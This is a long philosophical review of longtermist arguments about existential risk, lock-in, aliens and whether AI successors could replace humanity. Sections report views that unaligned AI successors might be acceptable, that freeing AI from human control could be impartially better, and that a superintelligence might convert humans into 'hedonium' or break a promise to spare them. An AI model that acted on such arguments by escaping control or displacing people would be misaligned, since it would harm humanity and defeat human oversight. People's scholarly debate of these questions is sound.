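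Suppose groups producing valorium control 30% of all resources, and the other 70% produces nothing of value. A future without catastrophe is then worth 0.3 of its maximum. With a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, raising those groups' share to 31% is worth 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, while raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. A change from 30% to 31% isn't drastic, so it doesn't fall under existential risk.

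One reader objected that dividing resources could support Dichotomy. If there are millions of groups, the good and bad ones may average out to about the same total in every surviving future, so surviving until the division happens would matter most. This would be right if the groups chose their values independently. But they may share a constitution, a religion or the same AI advisers, and anything that influences them all would change the total.

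Groups with different values could also trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority want as much total wellbeing as possible. Forethought suggests that the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy we can reach, and both would get almost everything they want. Groups might also find uses of resources that satisfy several views. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could create people who are very happy and very wise.

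Trade works less well between groups that want as much as possible of different things. If you and I each want every galaxy filled with temples, but to different gods, we have little to offer each other. The success of the correct moral view may then depend on how many resources its followers start with. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with insatiable desires as among people in general. If 1% of people are altruists, they would make up about 10% of this group, and they may still disagree with each other about what is good.

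The other danger is that groups will threaten to create things that others hate. The table shows when Forethought thinks trade would lead to a mostly great future, depending on which view of value is correct.

| Correct view of value | If groups carry out some threats | If nobody carries out threats |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the balance of goods over bads; bads don't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
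| Upper limit on the balance; bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit on goods, with bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit; bads don't weigh much more | Uncertain | Doubtful unless others' aims are easy to combine with it |
| No upper limit; bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Doubtful unless others' aims are easy to combine with it |

Trade also requires that many groups have some power and can rely on each other to keep agreements. If one person controls everything, nobody else has anything to bargain with. If decisions go by majority vote, the majority may ban what the minority most values. So whether trade makes the future good depends on institutions, which we can influence without changing the risk of extinction. These arguments made MacAskill more optimistic, though he still expects a surviving future to achieve only 5–10% of what it could.

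Forethought thinks that very good futures are a narrow target, and that reaching one without anyone aiming at it would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something links what people want with what is best. Markets made the world much richer although most people were only trying to enrich themselves. But people looking after their own interests have little reason to create happy strangers, and may have good reason to create servants who are unhappy.

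### What if we don't know which view is right?

We should be unsure about nearly all of this, and MacAskill and Assadi think our uncertainty itself counts against Dichotomy. If we give some credence to the view that futures fall into two clusters and some to the view that their value varies smoothly, our overall distribution gives plenty of probability to futures of middling value.

But we may still have to act as if Dichotomy were true if much more is at stake when it is. Whether more is at stake depends on how we compare value across moral theories, and there is no agreed way to do this. Suppose we give 10% credence to the view that the best use of resources is 1,000 times as good as an ordinary one, and 90% to the view that it is ten times as good. If we assume that an ordinary use has the same value on both views, the best use is worth on average 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 ordinary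 ones, so an ordinary future has less than 1% of the value of the best one. If we instead assume that the best use has the same value on both views, an ordinary future has on average 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 9%, of the value of the best one, which is about ten times as much.

The first method also has the strange result that the most extravagant view we can think of always dominates the average, as long as our credence falls more slowly than the claims grow. A 1% credence in a view on which the best use is 100,000 times as good as an ordinary one adds 1,000 to the average, while a 0.1% credence in a view on which it's ten billion times as good adds ten million. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a reason to distrust the method. But they also put different theories on one scale before averaging them in their own argument, so anyone who doubts that such comparisons make sense should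 find that argument less convincing too.

Uncertainty about the facts is easier to handle. In the world government case, suppose we think there's an 80% chance that civilisation, if it survives, will end up equally good whatever we do now. The 5% loss then matters only in the remaining 20% of cases, so the expected trajectory impact is 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, which exactly cancels the gain from survival. Anyone more confident than this should support the government. So survival can decide a particular case even if we aren't certain of Dichotomy, though we need to be quite confident of it when the possible loss is several times the gain.

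### Does anything but extinction last?

Someone who rejects Dichotomy might still put survival first because they think the effects of everything else fade. Wars end, dictatorships fall, and values change. If only extinction has permanent effects, we can do nothing lasting about the quality of the distant future. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument supports maximising the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives, rather than Maxipok, which is also about avoiding dystopias. AI alignment would then be a lower priority, because AI systems that replaced us would carry on such a civilisation. Of the arguments here, this one comes closest to justifying bare survival as an aim, though not specifically the survival of humans.

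One reply is that some future changes may be permanent. Lock-in means entering a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in is at least as likely as extinction this century, and they describe two main ways it could happen.

The first is through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Assadi defines as AI that can do almost all human labour more cheaply or better than humans. Laws and values now change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, but an AGI system needn't die. If a government assigned it to enforce a constitution, it could keep copies of itself in many places, compare them to detect errors, and reload an old version if its goals began to drift. One reader doubted that this would work forever, since a system that keeps learning may come to understand the words of its constitution differently. Reloading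 could undo such a change, but only if something recognised it as a mistake.

The second is through the settlement of space. An attacker might have to cross many light years to reach a defended star system, and the defenders could put clouds of dust in its path or threaten to destroy whatever it came for. If defence is much easier than attack, whoever first holds a star system may keep it permanently, even against a much richer enemy. The first division of space would then determine which values govern each part, unless the holders later trade with each other.

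Short-lived events can matter too if they happen shortly before a lock-in. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive during those twenty. MacAskill and Assadi therefore suggest having major treaties expire unless governments renew them, and temporarily banning claims on resources in space. Measures like these could improve the future even if they didn't change the risk of extinction.

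In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that MacAskill and Assadi argue against an implausibly strong form of Dichotomy. He is more drawn to the weaker claim that most lock-ins that predictably take us away from the best futures leave us with less than 10% of the value we'd otherwise have had. Most of these lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves, and a permanent loss of only 5% would be unusual. He accepts exceptions, such as a universe divided evenly between a good civilisation and a bad one, but thinks the weaker claim could still guide many of our choices. He also complains that showing Maxipok to be imperfect doesn't tell us how to find something better.

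Cotton-Barratt may well be right that Maxipok still works as a rule of thumb. The weaker Dichotomy supports the survival aim less, because a civilisation that has locked in only a tenth of its potential has still survived.

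## Does it matter whether the survivors are human?

A civilisation without humans could last for billions of years. If AI systems ran it and their lives went well, it might do as much for the impartial good as a human civilisation would, because an impartial standard counts interests regardless of species. By that standard, humans would have no special claim to the future, and other minds might have better lives or make better choices.

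On an impartial view, a unit of wellbeing counts the same whether a human or a digital mind has it. Suppose the resources that keep one person alive at a wellbeing of 10 could instead run a hundred digital minds at a wellbeing of 20 each. The digital minds would have 2,000 units between them, so on the total view it is better to run them. On a person-affecting view it isn't, because the digital minds would lose nothing by never existing, while the person would lose their life. The conflict between human survival and the impartial good therefore arises mainly for people who think that adding happy beings improves the world.

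The value of preventing our replacement depends on what the successors would do. Suppose a future under human control is worth 100 and total extinction is worth 0. If the successors would create a future worth 25, preventing the replacement gains 75, or three quarters as much as preventing total extinction. If their future would be worth 90, it gains only 10. If it would be worth 120, human survival would prevent a better future. These figures leave out the harm to people alive at the time. That harm would be terrible if the successors killed them, but on the total view it would be small compared with billions of years of wellbeing.

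### Should we make way for better minds?

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that we should one day let artificial minds take our place. Shiller assumes that we will be able to create minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we can leave out most human failings, such as cruelty, ageing and desires that can't be satisfied. The Earth's resources are limited, so the land and energy that support humans could instead support artificial minds with better lives.

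Shiller relies on the principle that we should greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations when we can do so at comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist. Most people already accept something similar when they think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving our descendants a much hotter planet. But our energy policies also affect who meets whom and which children they have. The people who suffer from the heat would not have existed without those policies, so if their lives are worth living, we haven't made them worse off. Anyone who still objects must think we have a reason to prefer a future with better-off people, whoever they are. Shiller sees no good way to accept this as a reason against lowering future wellbeing while rejecting it as a reason to raise it.

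His proposal is milder than it sounds. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each human generation being smaller than the one before, with artificial offspring to keep the final generations company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but not that refusing would be wrong. He would accept keeping a token number of humans in small communities if the existence of our species adds valuable diversity. But he finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all other animals, which would end the suffering of those in the wild.

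We might try to improve humans instead, but Shiller thinks designing good lives from scratch would be easier than repairing bodies that evolution didn't make easy to repair. Even a perfected human would need a lot of food and space.

The weakest part of Shiller's argument is the claim that replacing humanity would require little sacrifice. Many people very much want children, and giving that up would be a large sacrifice for them. If replacement is voluntary, they will keep having children while others stop, so the likely result is a mixed population of humans and artificial minds rather than human extinction. To leave the whole planet to artificial minds, Shiller would have to persuade nearly everyone to stop having children or drop his ban on force.

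AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) follows much of Shiller's reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if AI systems could experience far more pleasure per watt than humans, utilitarianism would require us to give them all our resources, and it takes this as a reason to reject utilitarianism. Shiller allows for this response, saying that sceptics can treat his argument as a *reductio* of its assumptions.

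The essay also claims that utilitarianism is a practical danger because many people who build AI are drawn to it. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept human extinction because they expect AI to be morally better than we are, and that about one in twenty would accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates. Much of the other evidence concerns personal and professional ties to the effective altruism movement, which tell us little about what anyone would choose. The essay accepts that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction.

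Its better argument is that nobody can control outcomes precisely, so people who would never choose extinction might still accept more risk of it. Suppose that keeping AI systems under permanent human control guarantees our survival and a future worth 40. Freeing them gives a 90% chance of a shared future worth 60 and a 10% chance that they kill us and create a future worth 20. Freeing them is better for the impartial good, with an expected value of 56, but it adds a 10% chance of human extinction.

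Torres worries that people who agree about preventing "human extinction" may want incompatible things, because one may want to preserve *Homo sapiens* while another wants to build its replacement. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. If an AI system of that kind killed everyone alive, "humanity" would survive by their definition, and Torres says the event would be more like genocide than the murder of all humanity.

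Torres objects to designing our own replacements. But Torres also mostly believes that extinction is bad because of how people die out, and on that view a voluntary version of Shiller's plan is hard to fault. The main worry would be that the last generations might despair at being the last, and it is unclear whether artificial company would help them.

### What would the successors be like?

Shiller assumes that we choose our successors and choose well. If an AI system took over against our will, we would have no assurance that it would be a good successor. *Unpicking Extinction*, a survey of views on the subject, points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against AI takeover doesn't depend on preserving biological humans. Yudkowsky expects misaligned AI to kill everyone, and thinks that most possible AI designs would leave a universe with far less of value in it. So his disagreement with people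 who welcome AI successors is partly about what those successors would do.

The successors might also be unconscious, which is why Greaves required survivors to be sentient. Accelerationists, who want as much intelligence in the universe as possible, have replied that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones. *Unpicking Extinction* finds this poorly supported. Assadi's opposite worry, that competition might eliminate consciousness, is also untested.

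Doubt about whether our successors would be conscious lowers their expected value, but not necessarily below ours. If there is a 70% chance that they would be conscious, and conscious successors would get twice as much wellbeing as we do from the same resources, their expected wellbeing is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times ours. This makes the large assumption that they would use the resources for wellbeing.

Even if our successors were conscious, their lives might not be good. Shiller's designers could give them good lives, but companies build AI systems to be useful. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting them threaten humanity. For example, confining a system, deceiving it in tests and rewriting its aims might all be sensible precautions,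 but most of us would object to doing any of these things to a person.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes whether an AI system deserves our concern from whether we should be happy with what it would do, and he thinks the second question matters more for the long run. A system's aims could determine what happens in billions of galaxies, and its own experiences might be a tiny part of that. He finds it just as reasonable to compare AI systems to corporations as to children, the comparison optimists often make. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space maximising something like profit, and we have no reason to assume this would be worth anything. We could also be misled, because companies will be able to build systems that are very good at seeming to deserve sympathy.

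Christiano still thinks that some unaligned AI systems would be good successors. He defines a good successor as one he would rather put in charge than take a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0, a good successor must create a future worth more than 90% as much as the one aligned AI would create. His main example, which he admits is impractical, is a civilisation that evolves inside a simulation. We would watch how its members treat others, and hand over control only if they seemed kind. Since a similar process produced us, it's hard to see why their values should be much worse than ours.

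For unaligned AI in general, he guessed in 2018 that successors flourishing on their own terms might recover 25% of the value we would lose by failing to build aligned AI. He added that more thought could move the figure down to 0% or above 90%. Preventing an AI takeover would be worth as much as preventing total extinction if the figure were 0%, but less than a tenth as much if it were above 90%. He would still prefer aligned AI to an unaligned AI that would probably be a good successor, because aligned AI would give us more time to think before doing anything irreversible.

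*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that people tend to picture unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser, or as something else with random or alien aims. This stereotype may explain low estimates of what such AI would be worth, though the paper's evidence that it is influential is a Twitter poll. Unaligned AI should be compared with what humans would actually do with the universe, and few of us devote our lives to the impartial good. AI systems that learn from human writing might pick up some of our better aims along with the rest.

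They might also lose them. Dan Hendrycks, another AI researcher, argues that competition between AI systems could favour selfish ones, which would lack the kinship and moral norms that restrain people. In the earlier example, suppose humans would spend 10% of their resources on making lives go well and AI successors 1%. If the rest did neither good nor harm, the successors' future would be worth only 14% as much as ours, even though they are better at turning resources into wellbeing.

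How the successors came to power would also be evidence. A commenter on *Unpicking Extinction* finds it hard to regard anyone who would commit murder as a worthy successor. A system that killed eight billion people against their will would probably not be kind to the minds it created afterwards, unless it had killed people because it cared only about the impartial good.

### Reasons to take our own side

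The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of change. Our biological descendants may have values we would dislike, but most of us don't conclude that we should stop them from existing. Hanson regards AI systems as descendants too, since they would inherit much from our minds and culture. He asks why we should be so much more partial to the descendants who share our DNA.

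Hanson's argument is a fair challenge to someone who values humanity as a kind of family, since people can love adopted children as much as biological ones. But being our descendants doesn't mean AI systems will serve the impartial good, so the argument might persuade us to be loyal to them without giving us any reason to expect good from them.

Bernard Williams defended loyalty to humans in his posthumously published essay "The Human Prejudice". He denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which we could be important or unimportant. If Williams is right, Sidgwick's "point of view of the Universe" is an illusion, and our activities can have significance only from our own point of view. Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who study our history and conclude that this part of the universe would be better off without us. He thought the only question left would be which side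 we are on.

Peter Singer objects that people ask the same question in wars and racial conflicts to silence anyone with doubts. His objection is a good reason to reject a loyalty that permits us to do whatever we like to outsiders, but a weaker reason to reject one that only lets us refuse to cooperate in our own destruction. A woman can defend her family against a fair-minded stranger without believing their lives are worth more than other people's.

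Samuel Scheffler gives a different reason, based on how much our lives depend on those who come after us. He asks how we would react if we knew we would live to a normal age but the Earth would end thirty days after our deaths. Many people would probably see less point in searching for a cure for cancer, and perhaps also in writing novels or having children. In another example, everyone becomes infertile, so no new people are born, but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects many of us to become despondent in such a world. He also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. Torres reports that Scheffler's list of what we would lose includes graceful dancing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes.

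We might not need biological humans for a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after ours. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that beings with a mixture of human and non-human qualities could help to provide one. Artificial offspring could continue cancer research, for example, if it were still needed. But they would have to care about some of the same things as we do. A civilisation of blissful minds with no songs, jokes or friendships might be excellent on the total view and still give Scheffler's readers little comfort.

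Johann Frick, in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017), argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He points to our capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, and to our sense of history. He thinks the right response is to ensure that humanity continues, but not necessarily to create as many humans as possible. Similarly, someone who values tigers as a species wants there to be tigers, but needn't want as many as possible. Frick can therefore regard extinction as a great loss without accepting that each extra happy person makes the world better.

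His view explains why we might refuse to replace humanity even with something better, just as a museum wouldn't destroy a Vermeer to make room for a slightly better painting. It is less clear what counts as humanity continuing. None of the capacities on his list requires human DNA, so an artificial civilisation that inherited our languages, arts and history might have some claim to be a continuation of ours.

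AI Frontiers recommends Eigenism, the view that we should each care about others' wellbeing in proportion to how closely we are connected with them. The essay says this avoids the conclusion that AI should replace us. But if each of eight billion people counts fully and each digital mind counts only a millionth as much, 10¹⁷ equally happy digital minds would still outweigh us by more than ten to one. So Eigenism would also have to limit the total weight given to distant minds.

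If any of these reasons is a good one, someone can want humanity to survive while accepting that another outcome would be impartially better. She needn't be wrong about the facts or about what impartiality requires. Similarly, a father who saves his own child from drowning when he could have saved two strangers may know that saving the strangers would have been impartially better. He would be mistaken only if he claimed to have chosen his child for impartial reasons.

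### Leaving us the Milky Way

In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses what might happen if we told a superintelligent machine to do whatever is morally best. Suppose the best outcome is the one with the greatest surplus of pleasure over pain. The machine might then turn everything it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human bodies are unlikely to be the most efficient arrangement, so it would use our matter too. This would kill everyone, even though the machine had no malice and had made no moral mistake.

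Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the machine converts almost all of the accessible universe but leaves us the Milky Way. Humans and other animals could live well there for billions of years, and perhaps develop into something greater. He is inclined to prefer this to the morally best outcome, and accepts that this preference means not giving morality absolute priority.

The cost as a share of the total is tiny. Bostrom says that there would still be a hundred billion galaxies for hedonium, but the expansion of the universe puts many of the galaxies we can see out of reach. Toby Ord estimates that about 20 billion are reachable in principle. If galaxies are equally useful, keeping one of them costs

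1 ÷ 20,000,000,000 = 5 × 10⁻¹¹

or 0.000000005% of the total. At half the speed of light, spacecraft could reach only a little over 100 million galaxies, by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's estimate, and the share would be just under 0.000001%. The Milky Way is larger than most galaxies, so its share of the stars would be somewhat higher.

In another paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds with an enormous capacity for wellbeing and 0.01% to humans. AI Frontiers says that this would leave humans in a terrarium. But if the split applied to everything within reach, humans would have two million galaxies.

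Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, defend a general version of Bostrom's compromise, in which we preserve the Earth and its surroundings for existing life and optimise the rest of the accessible universe. They leave open how large the surroundings should be. The Solar System might be enough, since only five of our probes are leaving it. They find the case for the compromise strong but not definitive, because they can't rule out the view that we should optimise the Earth as well. They also suggest that preserving what already exists may have some value of its own. If so, an outcome that includes a preserved Earth might be the best overall, with no loss of impartial good.

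Leaving the Milky Way to humans would give up only a tiny fraction of what is available, but it would still be an immense sacrifice to someone who cares only about the impartial good. "Astronomical Waste" assumes that each star could support ten billion people. On that assumption, the galaxy's hundred billion or more stars could support at least 10²¹ people at a time, more than a hundred billion times the present population. Hedonium would presumably do even better. This compromise easily achieves 90% of the possible value, but it isn't the best option.

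The two aims can also justify different levels of risk. If protecting the Milky Way increased the chance that the whole project failed by more than one in 20 billion, a strict maximiser of expected value would stop protecting it. In practice, protection would probably make failure less likely, since people who expect a machine to kill them will try to stop anyone from building it. But that is a reason to promise us a galaxy, and may not be a reason to keep the promise once we can no longer resist. A 1% chance that the machine breaks its word would hardly matter for the impartial good, but anyone who cares about human survival would work hard to remove it.

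A piece from Forethought proposes a similar compromise about power, in which humans hand many decisions to AI systems but keep nearby resources and a say in the decisions humans care about most. This might satisfy nearly everyone if it worked, but it would depend on the AI systems respecting the arrangement for as long as humans wanted to survive.

Agreeing on how to divide the galaxies wouldn't tell us how to divide our work today. The compromise is attractive because there are so many galaxies, but researchers and money are scarce. Suppose a team can spend the next year making sure that AI systems either spare humans or treat digital minds well. If it divided the year in the same proportion as the galaxies, it would spend less than two thousandths of a second on human survival. Nobody who wants to survive would accept that. Someone pursuing the impartial good has no reason to divide the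 year that way either, because her choice depends on what another month of each kind of work would achieve.

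## What changes if we count the rest of the universe?

Valuing total extinction at zero assumes that nobody else would use the planets and stars we leave behind. If somebody would, our survival adds only the difference in value between what we would do with those resources and what they would do. The essay *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* calls this difference humanity's "value-over-replacement", a term from sports statistics.

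Suppose our future is worth 100, and there is a 50% chance that another civilisation would replace us and create a future worth 80. The expected loss from our extinction would be 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 60. If the replacements' future would be worth more than 200, our survival would make the universe worse in expectation, even though our own future would be good. Someone who just wants us to survive can ignore this, because their reasons don't depend on who would replace us.

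### Would intelligence evolve again on Earth?

A pandemic that killed every human might spare most other animals. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for complex life for another 1.1 billion years, which is longer than animals have existed. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, thinks it more likely than not that some other species would develop a civilisation in that time.

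This depends on how hard it is to get from clever animals to a technological civilisation. If it usually takes fifty million years, it would almost certainly happen again. If it usually takes twenty billion years and we were lucky, the chance of a repeat is only about 5%. We can't infer much about which is true from the fact that it happened once, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it did.

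The chance that another species would replace us also depends on the catastrophe. A pathogen that infects only humans would leave other animals alive, but an AI system that killed us might still be around to stop a new species from taking over. So the chance of a replacement lowers the value of preventing some kinds of human extinction much more than others.

### How soon would we meet anyone?

Hanson's model is about "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and last until another such civilisation displaces them. It starts from the puzzle of why we exist so early. Suppose life has to get through n hard steps to reach our level, where a hard step is one that would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them in time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable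 twice as long has 2⁶ = 64 times the chance. Some small stars will last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so we'd expect most civilisations to appear around stars like those, far in the future.

Hanson and colleagues suggest that grabby civilisations will fill the universe long before then. Any civilisation that finds itself in an empty region, as we seem to, must therefore have appeared early. To turn this into numbers, they need three estimates:

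- They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. Hard steps that succeed in time should be spread roughly evenly over the available period, whatever their difficulty. The 1.1 billion years still to come suggest about four steps, and the 0.4 billion years before life appeared suggest about twelve. They use six as a cautious middle figure for the model.
- They estimate how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our own date as a typical one for a civilisation that might become grabby.
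- They infer that these civilisations expand very fast, because we see none. Light from a slow expansion would reach us long before the expansion did, while a fast one would arrive soon after its light.

On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and we would meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, a small fraction of 1% of the 20 billion that Ord thinks we could reach if nobody stopped us. If we died out, our neighbours would eventually take most of our share, but some would be lost in the meantime as stars burned out and the expansion of the universe carried galaxies out of reach.

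The model gives definite answers from very little data. We wouldn't be early if planets around small stars can't support advanced life, though Hanson and colleagues think this would require life to follow a narrow path like ours. The assumption that we'd see a grabby civilisation may also be wrong. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the lack of visible galaxy-sized engineering doesn't rule out machines that expand quietly. If so, the fact that we see no other civilisations is weaker evidence that there are none.

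MacAskill thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we were gone. If we put the chance of a new civilisation on Earth at 60%, and the two are independent, the chance that nobody replaces us is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. In a 2023 exchange that *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes, he said one could reasonably put both chances at 90%, which would leave only a 1% chance that nobody replaces us. Ord replied that he thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. Two well-informed people who agree about ethics can therefore differ by a large factor on how bad human extinction would be.

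### How much would others recover?

*Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, a 2025 series by Maxime Riché, bases that hypothesis on two others. The "civ-saturation hypothesis" is that other civilisations would claim most of the resources we would otherwise have used. The "civ-similarity hypothesis" is that they would get about as much value from those resources as we would. If both are true, then so is the existence neutrality hypothesis, that it matters little whether humanity settles space.

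In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché's best guess is that other civilisations would recover 84% of the resources humanity would otherwise have used, with 64% as a conservative estimate. The 64% figure comes from a 2019 analysis by Finnveden, in which we would get about 5% of the reachable universe and 36% of that would go unused without us. A new civilisation on Earth could raise the recovered share, while the decay of resources before they are recovered would lower it.

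These figures depend on a controversial assumption about how to make decisions. Causal decision theory counts only what our choices cause, while evidential decision theory also counts what they are evidence of. A large enough universe contains exact copies of us, who will do whatever we do, so on this second theory we should choose as if we were choosing for all of them. A crowded universe gets more weight than an empty one because it contains more copies of us.

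An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose our region is equally likely to be empty or crowded. If it's empty, we would use 100 units of resources, all of which would go to waste without us. If it's crowded, we would use 10, and others would recover 9 of those if we were gone. Counting only our own effects, others recover 9 units out of 110, or 8%. But if we also count the effects of our copies, and there are a hundred times as many copies in the crowded case, others recover 900 units out of 1,100, or 82%. Riché accepts that the saturation hypothesis is mostly incorrect under causal decision theory, which counts only our own effects.

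Riché also suggests that people who are unsure between the two theories may end up following the evidential one, because the number of copies makes its stakes much larger. This resembles the method of averaging moral theories that MacAskill and Assadi distrusted, in which the view on which the stakes are highest always wins. Anyone who shares their distrust has a reason to give the 84% figure less weight.

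*The Convergent Path to the Stars* argues that only certain kinds of species are likely to reach space, and that we know too little to move far from the assumption that we are typical of them. Other writers have suggested how we might differ. Tomasik thinks humans are probably more compassionate than a random alternative, though he can imagine a civilisation descended from bonobos doing better. Anthony DiGiovanni points to factory farming, and to research suggesting that humans are unusually prone to planned aggression for a primate.

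Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect our descendants to do better by our standards than aliens would, because what we would want after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and human brains. This is a good reason to prefer our descendants if value depends on what *we* would want. But alien philosophers could use the same argument to prefer their own descendants, and from Sidgwick's point of view of the universe it's hard to see why our values should take priority. A better reason to prefer ourselves may be that our own future is the only one we can try to improve.

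If other civilisations would recover 84% of the resources and use them 90% as well, they would produce about 76% of the value (0.84 × 0.9). Preventing extinction would then be worth about a quarter of the usual figure. Riché concludes that, under the neutrality hypothesis, longtermists should do less about nuclear war and engineered pathogens and more to ensure that any space-faring civilisation we create has good aims. One suggestion is to give early AI systems an aversion to settling space, which we could remove later if alignment succeeds. If alignment failed, the aversion might leave space to a civilisation with better aims, but it would not stop the AI systems from killing people.

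### Working out the adjustment for aliens

MacAskill gives a formula for how aliens affect F, the share of the best feasible value that we can expect to achieve if we survive. Value means the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe. Ignoring aliens, the expected value of our future is f and the value of the best feasible one is f\*, so F = f/f\*. Suppose that without us, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources we would have used. He makes three simplifying assumptions: we and the aliens would split the resources we both want evenly, we would use them equally well on average, and value is proportional to resources.

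Without us, the aliens produce fA. With us, they keep half of what they would have had, so they use A/2 and we use 1 − A/2. The total is

f(1 − A/2) + fA/2 = f

so our survival adds f − fA, or f(1 − A). In our best feasible future, we use our share at the higher value f\* while the aliens carry on as before. Our existence then adds

f\*(1 − A/2) + fA/2 − fA = f\*(1 − A/2) − fA/2

and dividing the first result by the second gives

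F = f(1 − A) / (f\*(1 − A/2) − fA/2)

MacAskill's published formula is F = (f − fA/2)/(f\* − fA/2), which doesn't follow from these assumptions. It subtracts what the aliens lose to us, but still counts us as using everything, including the part we lose to them. The table compares the two formulas when f\* = 1 and f = 0.1.

| A | Value our survival adds | F from the stated assumptions | F from the published formula |
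|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.053 |

In the last row, aliens would use everything just as well as we would, so our survival should add nothing on average. Only the corrected formula gives that result. Both formulas still lower F whenever f is positive and below f\*, so the mistake doesn't affect MacAskill's conclusion that aliens leave us further from the best we could do.

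Aliens also reduce the value of our survival more than the value of making the future better. Compared with an empty universe, our survival is worth 1 − A times as much, while using our own resources better is worth 1 − A/2 times as much, because we would still have our share to improve. If A is 0.9, survival is worth 10% as much and improvement is worth 55% as much.

An AI takeover can now be worse than total extinction. If AI systems filled our share with worthless structures, the aliens would have A/2 of the resources instead of A, so the takeover would be worth −fA/2 relative to extinction. Someone who wants Earth-originating intelligent life to survive should still prefer the takeover, but someone pursuing the impartial good should prefer that we die out and the aliens get all the resources.

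Because of this, MacAskill suggests measuring value from a baseline of worthless AI takeover when comparing it with other problems, and says that aliens would still lower F. But on his own assumptions, F would still be f/f\*, because our survival would add f(1 − A/2), the best feasible future would add f\*(1 − A/2), and the factor (1 − A/2) cancels. All these results assume that meeting aliens only means dividing a fixed amount of resources. Trade could make the meeting better for everyone, and war or threats could make it much worse.

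### Should distant lives affect our choices?

The calculations so far ignore everyone whose life would be the same whatever we did. A ranking of outcomes that always allows this is called separable. Suppose X and Y are two groups of people we might create, and Z is everyone whose life is the same either way. On a separable ranking, X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y. The total view is separable, but the average view, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, is not.

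Parfit's objection to the average view is that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Suppose a couple could have a child with a wellbeing of 5. If everyone else who ever lives averages 4, the child raises the average. But if Egyptologists discover that ancient lives were so good that the average is 6, the child lowers it.

Despite this objection, giving up separability might seem to avoid the argument from astronomical numbers. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1. We can either raise everyone to 2 or add any number of new people at 1.5. On the total view, adding people is better if we add enough of them, but on the average view, raising the existing people is always better, because no number of new people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2.

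Now suppose the universe also contains ten trillion past animals with an average wellbeing of 0, and that we could add a hundred billion new people. Raising the existing people's wellbeing brings the overall average to about 0.002, while adding the new people brings it to about 0.016. Adding people is therefore now better on the average view as well as the total view.

In general, adding k people with a wellbeing of w to a background population of N with an average of c changes the average by

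k(w − c)/(N + k)

When N is much larger than k, this is close to k(w − c)/N, so adding twice as many people makes twice the difference. The average view then behaves like a critical-level view, which adds up how far each new life is above a fixed level, in this case c. Tarsney and Thomas prove that the same happens with variable-value views, on which extra people matter less as the population grows. Several, but not all, egalitarian views also become additive.

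The background population seems to be large. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that there have been at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. Weighted by lifespan and number of neurons, the mammals still count for about 10¹³. If there is life elsewhere, at least 99% of it should be beyond our reach, because the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach.

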